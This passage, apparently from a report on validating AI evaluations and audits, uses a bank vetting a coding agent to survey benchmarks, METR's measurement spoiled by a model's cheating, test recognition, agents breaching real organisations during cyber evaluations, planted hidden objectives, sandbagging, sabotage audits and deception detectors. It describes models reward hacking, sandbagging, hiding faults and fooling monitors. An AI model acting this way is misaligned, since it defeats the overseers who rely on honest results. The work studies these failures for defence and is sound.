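Caban argues that these problems multiply. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity in the choice of tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the grading, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). He presents this only as a heuristic, since validity has no agreed unit and errors sometimes cancel, for example when the tasks are too easy and the grader is too strict. Caban couldn't calculate a total for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined. Four use a fixed rule for grading, so there is no second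 grader to compare it with. For the fifth, which uses an AI grader for some tasks, nobody has published a comparison with human marks.

### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a fixed way of scoring. For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) collected 210 AI safety benchmarks. They coded by hand which risks each one tests for, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and how it connects that measure to real harm.

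Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for risks that their designers already understood. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar risk, five bring in problems known from other areas of machine learning, and two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. Testers can't write items for dangers they haven't imagined, but they can set up open-ended situations and see what happens. About two-thirds of the benchmarks consist of single exchanges with a model, which makes them a poor guide to an agent that works for hours. Only about a third clearly specify the risks they leave out. Caban cites a separate analysis of almost 195,000 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, a risk close to the bank's concern.

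Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a rate of passes and failures. This leaves out how bad each failure is and how often the situation comes up. They give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. Its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. But requests about sexual content are also much more common in a large record of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives one failure in about 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 110 for sexual content, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.)

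Weighting a model's score by use measures its total potential harm rather than how often it answers badly. In a demonstration with American teenagers, Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol causes about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5 in conversations about suicide attempts. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, and the difference comes mostly from ChatGPT's much larger number of users. A health ministry might use the weighted figure to decide which company to talk to first, but it doesn't help a parent choose between the two chatbots.

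Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts in their review as trends, because they depend on manual coding. The review also counts each benchmark once, however many laboratories use it, and doesn't cover the long private tests that developers run on their agents. A narrow benchmark isn't necessarily a bad one. If a buyer cares about one known risk, a fixed test for that risk may be what they need, as long as nobody presents the result as a measure of overall safety.

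### One model, three time horizons

A measurement can also fail when applied to a new model. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model kept cheating by trying to get credit in ways the tasks didn't allow. R&D World reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated.

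METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 once they put on boots.

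The model was the same in all three calculations. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's ability, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overestimates the model's ability, since real work doesn't usually have the same loopholes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

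METR set its scoring rule in advance, which is good practice, but the rule dated from when cheating was too rare to matter much. The failed measurement was still informative, because a bank that wants an agent to respect its rules should care more about the cheating than about the time horizon.

### When a model recognises the test

Suppose the bank's agent recognises three-quarters of the imitation jobs as tests and plants no flaws in those, but plants a flaw in 4% of the rest. The firm will measure a rate of 1%, while the real rate at the bank, where nothing looks like a test, will be 4%. If the agent learns to recognise every imitation job, the firm will measure zero.

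Evaluation awareness affects tests of maximum capability less than tests of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. Recognising a test of whether it can find a security flaw doesn't help a model find one. The model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, but a success still proves it has the ability. In a propensity test, a model that recognises the test can easily behave well without being trustworthy.

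Apollo Research ran into this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The model often said that it seemed to be in a test. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo Research concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises Anthropic for treating this as a procedural footnote when it should have been a cause for alarm. The finding was certainly important information about the tests, but it was not evidence that the model was misaligned. An evaluator is also more useful when it reports an inconclusive result than when it reports a clean result it doesn't believe.

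Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a weak measure of how often it recognises a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned it less than Opus 4.5 did, but in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic says the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. The post predicts that later models will get better at spotting tests and mention it less, which would lower the count even as models recognised more tests.

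According to METR's review (2026), Anthropic can rely on a clean alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 only if it also claims that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. That claim needs its own evidence, and it becomes harder to defend as models improve.

Since then, developers have mainly tried to make tests more realistic, as Anthropic did in its audits of Opus 5. This removes many of the clues that an agent is being tested, but researchers still need to measure how much the remaining ones affect its behaviour. They could run the same job with and without an obvious sign that it is a test, and compare the agent's behaviour. If it behaves worse without the sign, the results of the original test are too favourable. Finding no difference would be mildly reassuring, though the agent may have spotted some other clue in both versions.

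### The test environment is part of the tool

Evaluations of agents need an environment, such as an imitation company with imitation servers, and that environment can fail like any other part of the evaluation. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation. METR later investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

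These failures harmed outsiders who had never agreed to take part, and they also make the results hard to interpret. A score for attacking imitation servers is supposed to measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, which no longer hold if the model can reach the real internet. The testers also can't easily tell what the behaviour reveals about the model's tendencies, because a model that believes everything around it is part of an exercise may attack a real company without intending real harm. The attack harms the company either way, and the bank would still want to know whether the model checks before it acts.

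The firm's report to the bank should describe the environment as carefully as the test items, including what the agent could reach and who confirmed it. An unexplained outside connection would count against the evaluation even if every score looked normal.

### Whether a science of evaluation has to come first

Some evaluators have called for a "science of evals", by analogy with aviation. Early aviators were mostly trying to fly at all, and safety standards didn't have good statistics behind them until about 1960. Supporters want evaluators to be able to say what a test measures, how much of the range of possible situations it covers, and whether the result holds elsewhere. Ideally, an evaluator could say that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening under normal use. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper bound on the failure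 rate, so supporting that claim would take about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, in situations that resemble normal use.

Critics reply that this is too much to ask. Proving that a model will never do something dangerous is far harder than finding one situation in which it does, and a single convincing demonstration can be enough to make people act. They also point out that aeroplanes are safe because engineers know what conditions the planes will fly in and keep them within those conditions. The bank can restrict its agent in the same way. However, a few variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, cover much of what affects a wing, while an agent that reads files from strangers can encounter almost any input.

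The supporters' best answer is that even if a firm says its evaluation can find problems but can't rule them out, its customers will hear "we ran all the tests and found nothing" as good news, especially when a release depends on it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* suggests asking whether a model that passed every test for a property would have that property. If not, the developer needed better tests.

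But some decisions can't wait for those tests. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) start from the decision an evaluation is meant to inform. A test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a reckless release, and one that is too strict can keep a useful model off the market and make people stop trusting the test. Gekker, Segal and colleagues want evaluators to agree with decision-makers on the threat and the threshold before anyone sees a result.

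Seen this way, even METR's three figures could be useful for some decisions. If the bank wants to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol can usually complete software tasks like METR's that take a person two hours, all three suggest that it can. If the tasks take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, the figures of 11.3 and 71 hours suggest that it usually can't and the figure of more than 270 hours suggests that it can, so the measurement doesn't help the bank decide.

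The bank can't yet do the same with its sabotage score. A low score would be a reason to investigate, but an agent could score 98% either because it is sound or because it recognised the imitation jobs. Nobody knows how a saboteur would have scored. To find out, the firm would have to run its evaluation on agents with deliberately planted faults.

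## Testing audit tools on models with known hidden faults

The testing firm could find out how a saboteur would score by training one as a model organism and testing it. In an auditing game, auditors search such a model for its planted fault without being told what it is.

### The model that put chocolate in every recipe

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a well-known early auditing game. The researchers gave a language model a reward-hacking objective, meaning it tries to get high marks from the system that grades it in training, whether or not people would like the result. They also trained it to hide this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

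One way to plant such an objective is to train a model on invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues adapted this method from the 2025 game. In their example of a background story for the documents, an Oxford study finds that automated graders across the AI industry favour things that users dislike, and people share funny examples of recipes that inappropriately include chocolate. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an auditing-game model that puts chocolate into every recipe and asks for tips. These and dozens of other odd habits all come from one hidden motivation, which an auditor has to work out to win the game.

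Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. More teams would help, but expert auditors are scarce, and nobody can replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaces the human team with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like. The agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the figure to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

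Interpretability tools, which analyze the model's internal computations, and a search through its training data were key to winning. The bank's auditors would need the vendor's cooperation to use either.

### Fourteen faults in 56 models

All of these attempts concerned a single fault in a single model. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some are obvious, such as constantly flattering the user. Others appear only in certain situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The bank would worry about the one in which the model, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem and presents it as a complete solution.

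The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which people had observed it.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make the audit too easy. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The first gave the model examples of evasive answers to copy. The second also showed it confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced both confession rates to 2% or less. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of suppressing confessions gives four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

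The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. In each configuration, it audited each target 16 times, for a total of 896 runs. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the guesses to be right.

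| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only talks to the target | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many openings of texts, and the target continues them | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper model sets up many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model writes the first words of many answers, and the target has to finish them | 51.6% |
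| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in simulated situations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees extra answers from the target with its internal state pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the inside of the model, although a vendor would have to allow unusual kinds of prompting.

These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found the animal welfare behaviour, in which the model withholds information that might help users harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but it found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With the Petri summaries, it found them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. A bank that chose between the two tools by their averages would miss that each is better at finding a different behaviour.

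The agent finds some behaviours nearly every time and others almost never, and repeating the audit does little to help find the second group. A success rate of 58% therefore doesn't mean that two audits will find 82% of faults, as they would if each run had an independent 58% chance of finding each fault.

### Why the training method matters so much

Scaffolded text completion succeeded in about 85% of runs on the models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have succeeded in about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations, which is only modestly better than chat alone.

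The likely reason is that the first group was trained on thousands of reports of its own odd behaviour. A model trained this way may write another such report when it gets the opening of a document and no instruction to act as an assistant. Training conversations contain examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it.

Conversations can also contain clues to hidden behaviour. In one case, the target model's hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Chat alone rarely revealed this, because the auditing agent had no reason to claim to work there. When the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

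The hardest models had learned the behaviour from conversations and had also been shown confessions as examples to avoid. The tools' average success rate on these models was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. So if the bank's agent resembles this group, it hardly matters which of these tools the auditors buy. Nobody knows which group a commercial model with an accidental fault would resemble most, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

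The poor result for honesty steering also depends on the tool's design. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a redesigned version found the behaviour in roughly 83% to 91% of runs on the models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. The redesigned version matched scaffolded text completion on the same models. These were the easier models, and the new tool's designers ran the test, but the difference is large enough to show that the 22.3% result reflects one implementation of honesty steering rather than the whole idea.

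### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Without the helper model, the agent could call the text completion tool at any time, but in two-thirds of runs it never did. The version with the helper model worked better largely because it generated and ran a batch of prompts at once.

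Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering often made the target admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it would rarely have raised otherwise.

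The agent could also fail to draw the right conclusion from evidence it already had. For the model that cheats on impossible programming problems, one interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Someone who already knew about the cheating would have recognised the clue at once, so checking a tool's output against a known fault can make the tool look better than it is.

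A validation study therefore measures a tool together with the person or AI agent using it, just as the plaque study measured a scanner together with five trained readers. If the bank's auditors use the same tool with a more capable agent, they may well get better results than these, and the ranking of the tools could change.

### Ten guesses and no sound models

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent searches each one on that premise. Sheshadri and colleagues report no runs on a model without a planted behaviour, so their figures estimate sensitivity but not the false-positive rate.

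The ten guesses per run make this more serious. If at most one guess per run is right, only about 6% of guesses are correct even with the best tool. On a sound model, the agent would presumably still submit ten guesses, as its instructions require, and all would be wrong. Someone at the bank would have to check each one. If the checkers wrongly confirm 5% of false accusations, and these errors are independent, about 40% of sound models would end up with at least one confirmed fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

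The generous scoring also makes it hard to know how much the agent learned from the target. Flattery and self-promotion are familiar faults of chatbots, so an agent that never spoke to the target might still include them in its ten guesses. Running the agent with no access to the target would show how many successes come from guessing.

This matters less for comparing tools, which is what AuditBench was built to do. Every tool gets ten guesses, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools using 12 of the models included in the results.

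Including sound models for comparison can change how a test's results are interpreted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review their answers, and five sound models for comparison. They tried ten ways of making the models reveal the bad behaviour, such as forcing an answer to begin with particular words. The faulty models sometimes showed it, but the sound ones did so about equally often. Without the sound models, each of these cases would have looked like a successful detection of the hidden fault.

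Anthropic's second auditing agent, which builds a test for a particular behaviour, did better on a comparison of this kind. In 88% of runs, its test could distinguish a model with that behaviour from one without it. But a researcher has to specify the behaviour, and the bank doesn't know which one to specify.

### Planted faults and accidental ones

A hidden fault in a commercial model probably arose by accident during ordinary training. A test on planted faults is therefore useful to the bank only if those faults resemble accidental ones.

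Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal workings. An accidental fault may be more spread out. But Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models to hide the faults. A model with an accidental fault may have had no such training, and might even discuss the fault openly in its written reasoning. So it isn't clear whether the measured success rates are too high or too low as estimates for accidental faults.

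The planted fault may also be weaker than its label suggests. Before using the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, Kane and colleagues filtered them by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour, and kept seven. If a model hardly has the fault, an auditor who finds nothing may be right, even though the benchmark counts this as a miss. The Llama models behind the main results all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, but some by much more than others.

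A model may also have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 audit records for unintended behaviour and found that many of their models continued past the end of an answer and made up a reply from the user. The cause was a bug in one set of training data. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. An auditor who had reported this fault would have been right about the model, but the benchmark would have counted the guess as wrong. Finding an accidental fault in such carefully made models is also some evidence that auditing for such faults can work.

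Kane and colleagues tested their own tool on faults that had arisen by accident. The tool trains a small, random share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

In an earlier large search, researchers had found prompts that made one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of its adjustable parameters, false claims about running code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, and the other two behaviours each reached 0%.

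This is closer to the bank's situation, because no one had planted the fault. But the ground truth is weaker, since a search that finds no prompt doesn't prove that none exists. The auditor also has to suspect the right behaviour before using the tool. Kane and colleagues have not compared the tool with other methods in a realistic audit.

### From Llama to frontier models

Llama 3.3 70B is well behind the best models of 2026. A more capable model may be better at recognising an audit and keeping a consistent cover story. It will also have many habits of its own, so an auditor has more to sort through. Auditors also improve because they can use the new models as assistants, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

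In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The other two were not saboteurs. Petri, the automated tool, produced about 2,100 records of simulated situations for each variant. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

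He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for both sound models.

The automated part alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The software nearly always recognised the sabotage when it summarised individual situations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report. The other two saboteurs had average scores no worse than those of the sound models, and the researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring situations himself. Averages are a poor way to find rare faults, so a bank that receives only the average score from its auditors should ask for the worst cases too.

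This result is encouraging, but catching three saboteurs out of three is consistent with a miss rate of up to 63% at the usual 95% bound, and clearing two sound models out of two is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 78%. The saboteurs were also "overt", meaning they weren't trained to hide from an audit. One model's private reasoning included the statement that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The sound models generally behaved worse than the Claude models on sale at the time, which made the task harder than it needed to be. Treutlein and colleagues name subtler sabotage, concealment and evaluation awareness as the problems to test next.

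### Having someone try to beat the audit

In most of these tests, the people who planted the fault were not trying to defeat the auditors. The AuditBench models, for example, resist requests to confess, but nobody adapted them to evade the other tools. Some AI safety researchers propose testing oversight (any process meant to catch a model's bad actions) by having a separate team try to make it fail. The team knows how the oversight works and is allowed to train the model. It wins if it produces a model that does something bad and still gets a good report.

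Such a test needs a bad action that looks harmless to the overseers but that the organisers can identify with certainty. At the bank, the attacking team might train a copy of the agent to write code that creates a particular file on a server it isn't supposed to reach. The file does no damage, but its presence proves that the code got past the reviewers. Getting access to the server is also the hard part of a real attack, so a model that can't create the file probably can't carry out a real attack either.

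When no such marker is possible, the organisers can withhold some of what they know from the overseers. For example, the overseers could judge a model's forecasts about a past political crisis without knowing how it ended.

An ordinary test measures how often the process catches the faults that somebody happened to include. Suppose all four flaws that the bank's engineers missed were of the same kind. The miss rate in the trial was 8%, but an agent that knew this weakness could use only flaws of that kind and get nearly all of them through. An attacking team looks for such weaknesses, and if it searches hard and finds none, the bank has evidence about the worst case as well as the average one.

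That evidence is weaker if the attackers lack time or skill, because they may fail to beat even a poor audit. A capable model may also find something they missed. The proposal's supporters partly address this by using the same model that the company wants to deploy, in the same setting, which avoids extrapolating from weaker models but means repeating the exercise for each new one. A model could also deliberately underperform when the attackers train it, to protect a weakness in the audit that it could exploit later. The supporters think the necessary skills would show up earlier in easier tests, which is plausible but not certain.

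*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tries the idea on a small scale with Llama 2 7B and a word game. The model gives a one-word clue, and a partner picks words that seem related. The score is the number of good words the partner picks before hitting a bad one. The model trains on an overseer's estimate of this score, but the overseer ignores two of the four bad words. With ordinary training, the overseer's estimate averaged 4.22, while the true score was 2.78. When the researchers also rewarded the model for fooling the overseer, the true score fell to 1.73, but the estimate fell only to 4.00.

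In another version, a second model pointed out bad words that the overseer might have missed. The reward for fooling the overseer then lowered the true score only slightly, from 2.95 to 2.87. The game is far simpler than reviewing software, but it shows how an opponent can help distinguish a fragile method from a sturdy one.

Two larger studies used human opponents. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of auditors to find models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. In a practice round, the attackers made only a token effort, and the auditors mostly succeeded, though they missed one of the two sandbagging models. In the real round, the attackers made five new models and tried to win. Some were sound but had harmless oddities that might look suspicious. After a combined 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five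 correctly, having wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates. Still, someone who had seen only the practice round would have been far too confident in the same kinds of methods.

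More usefully, the auditors found in the second phase that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagging model's full ability. The training sometimes improved sound models too, so it couldn't reliably distinguish them from sandbaggers. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. However, these planted faults may be easier to remove than natural ones.

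In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert play a dishonest AI researcher. The expert carried out ten research projects honestly, then redid them while trying to make the main conclusion wrong, producing 12 sabotaged versions in all. Twenty-five auditors examined the complete records, with 90 minutes for each project, help from AI models and permission to run experiments. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

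When a rating of 54% or higher for the chance of sabotage counted as a flag, auditors flagged the project in 51% of audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of audits of honest ones. With the 10% base rate from the bank example, a pass would lower the chance of sabotage only to about 7%. The auditors could also make five guesses at how the expert had sabotaged the project. They fully identified a piece of sabotage 17% of the time, and 16 of the 33 that the expert had planted were missed by every auditor who looked.

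The best AI auditors seemed to do better than people, even though they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the sabotage, but there were only ten research questions, so its lead over people could be due to chance. The expert who sabotaged the research also had an unusual advantage, because they knew the honest result before setting out to change it.

Shenoy and colleagues tested how well people audit a record of work, so their error rates don't apply to audits that question a model directly. The rates are more relevant to the bank's engineers, who review what the agent writes. The colleagues who supplied the 46 flaws these engineers caught had no particular incentive to get them past review. The bank could repeat the trial, show the colleagues which flaws the engineers missed last time, and pay them for each new flaw the engineers miss.

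## Whether interpretability tools and lie detectors can be validated

So far the bank's auditors have judged the agent by what it writes and does, but the vendor could also let them look inside it. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. An interpretability tool turns some of these numbers into a statement that people can understand, such as "the model thinks this is a test" or "this answer is a lie". This could help the bank because an agent that behaves perfectly during an audit may still compute something different from an honest agent. But somebody has to check that the tool's statements are true.

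### What the tools claim

Researchers use some tools to claim that a model's internal state *represents* something. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's activations. Suppose they record the activations while the model writes 1,000 sound programs and 1,000 programs with a planted flaw, and the probe learns to tell the two sets apart. The activations then contain some information that differs between the sets. That information could be about the flaw or about something trivial, such as the length of the programs. Even if it is about the flaw, the model may not use it.

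Researchers use other tools to make the stronger claim that a state *causes* a behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, rates confidence in probes as low and confidence in causal tests of a model's mechanisms as medium. Tying a conclusion to the exact arithmetic in the weights could give high confidence, but when the plan was published, researchers had managed this only for toy language models.

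Four checks are available for claims of either kind:

- Run the tool on a network of the same shape with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, though its activations still reflect the text it receives. If the tool's findings look just as good there, they are not evidence of anything the trained model learned.
- Change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted while everything else stays the same.
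- Use the tool to make predictions about new cases, preferably ones unlike those it was built on.
- Compare the tool with something simpler, such as reading the model's answers or asking it a question.

The last check, beating black-box baselines (methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs), is harder than it sounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it as a goal researchers are still working towards.

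### Random directions that score well

Sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular interpretability tools of recent years, have done badly on the first of these checks. A sparse autoencoder tries to break activations down into simpler ingredients, called features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction that stands for one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature. Most strengths are zero at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses, such as deadlines or deception. If they could list every feature in a model, they could search the list for dangerous ones.

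Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality scores were similar to those for trained networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. This is a problem for the bank, because a habit of planting flaws would probably be rare, and so would any feature that represented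 it.

The researchers then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts were random and either fixed or allowed to change only a little. If the standard tests measured real discoveries, the ordinary autoencoders should have scored much higher.

| Test | Ordinary version | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
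| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a short description when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept, such as sentiment, from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is an intervention that changes features so that the model outputs that Paris is in Japan, then checks that it still outputs that people in Paris speak French. Success is not strong evidence by itself that the features are real, because with tens of thousands of directions to choose from, it is possible to find a combination that produces the edit even if the directions are close to random. An intervention therefore needs a random baseline too.

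The result is less damning than the table suggests. The closest matches mostly come from a version in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Such a direction can still learn a lot, because it can have a similarity of 0.6 with something the autoencoder has learned. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. A new autoencoder that clearly beat the random versions would have better evidence behind it than most do now.

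### Deciding which answers are lies

The bank might prefer a narrower tool, such as a lie detector. Its auditors could ask the agent whether it has ever planted a flaw and use the detector to judge the answer. To validate the detector, they would need many answers they know to be lies and many they know to be honest. Researchers testing a polygraph on humans can at least ask people about things they certainly remember. With a language model, researchers can easily establish that a statement is false, but it is much harder to establish that the model believed it was false.

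In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to test such a detector. The paper mainly concerns strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does. Even by this undemanding standard, they find three problems with labelling examples.

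Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex rather than a strategy. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining works. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It may have been planning to evade the monitor, or it may have learned a habit of writing critically about some people without being aware of why. If it was a habit, a detector of strategic deception would be correct not to flag it. Researchers can investigate by changing the situation and seeing whether the model adapts, but this takes work for every example.

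Role-play causes a different problem. In one item from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether classified documents are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described itself snapping to attention, as if it were writing a scene in a novel. When asked who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. An actor who plays a liar isn't lying to the audience, so a detector built on such examples may have learned to recognise acting. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tries eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. It also says that some probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies rather than deception.

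The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So the first prompt seems to have changed Gemini's view of what it was, and a researcher who labelled its answer a lie would have been wrong. A detector that correctly classified the answer as honest would then be marked as making an error.

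### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all of them are worth pursuing and that none is enough alone.

Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false instead of trying to establish intent to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a model that deceives strategically will usually have to make some. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes, so the same three problems apply. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers after a certain phrase may know they are wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

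Researchers could also label answers as honest or deceptive using the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it is going to mislead the user, there is little doubt that the answer is deceptive. But any deception the model doesn't write down would be labelled honest. A tool that only detects incriminating words would therefore score very well, and the test wouldn't show whether it can detect unwritten deception, which future models may be more capable of.

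Another option is to train a model to hold a belief and to deny holding it. Many model organisms are made this way. Smith and colleagues were originally optimistic about this approach, but training doesn't always instil the belief, and checking whether it has raises the same problem as before, which is determining what the model believes. Checking is harder if the model has also learned to hide the belief.

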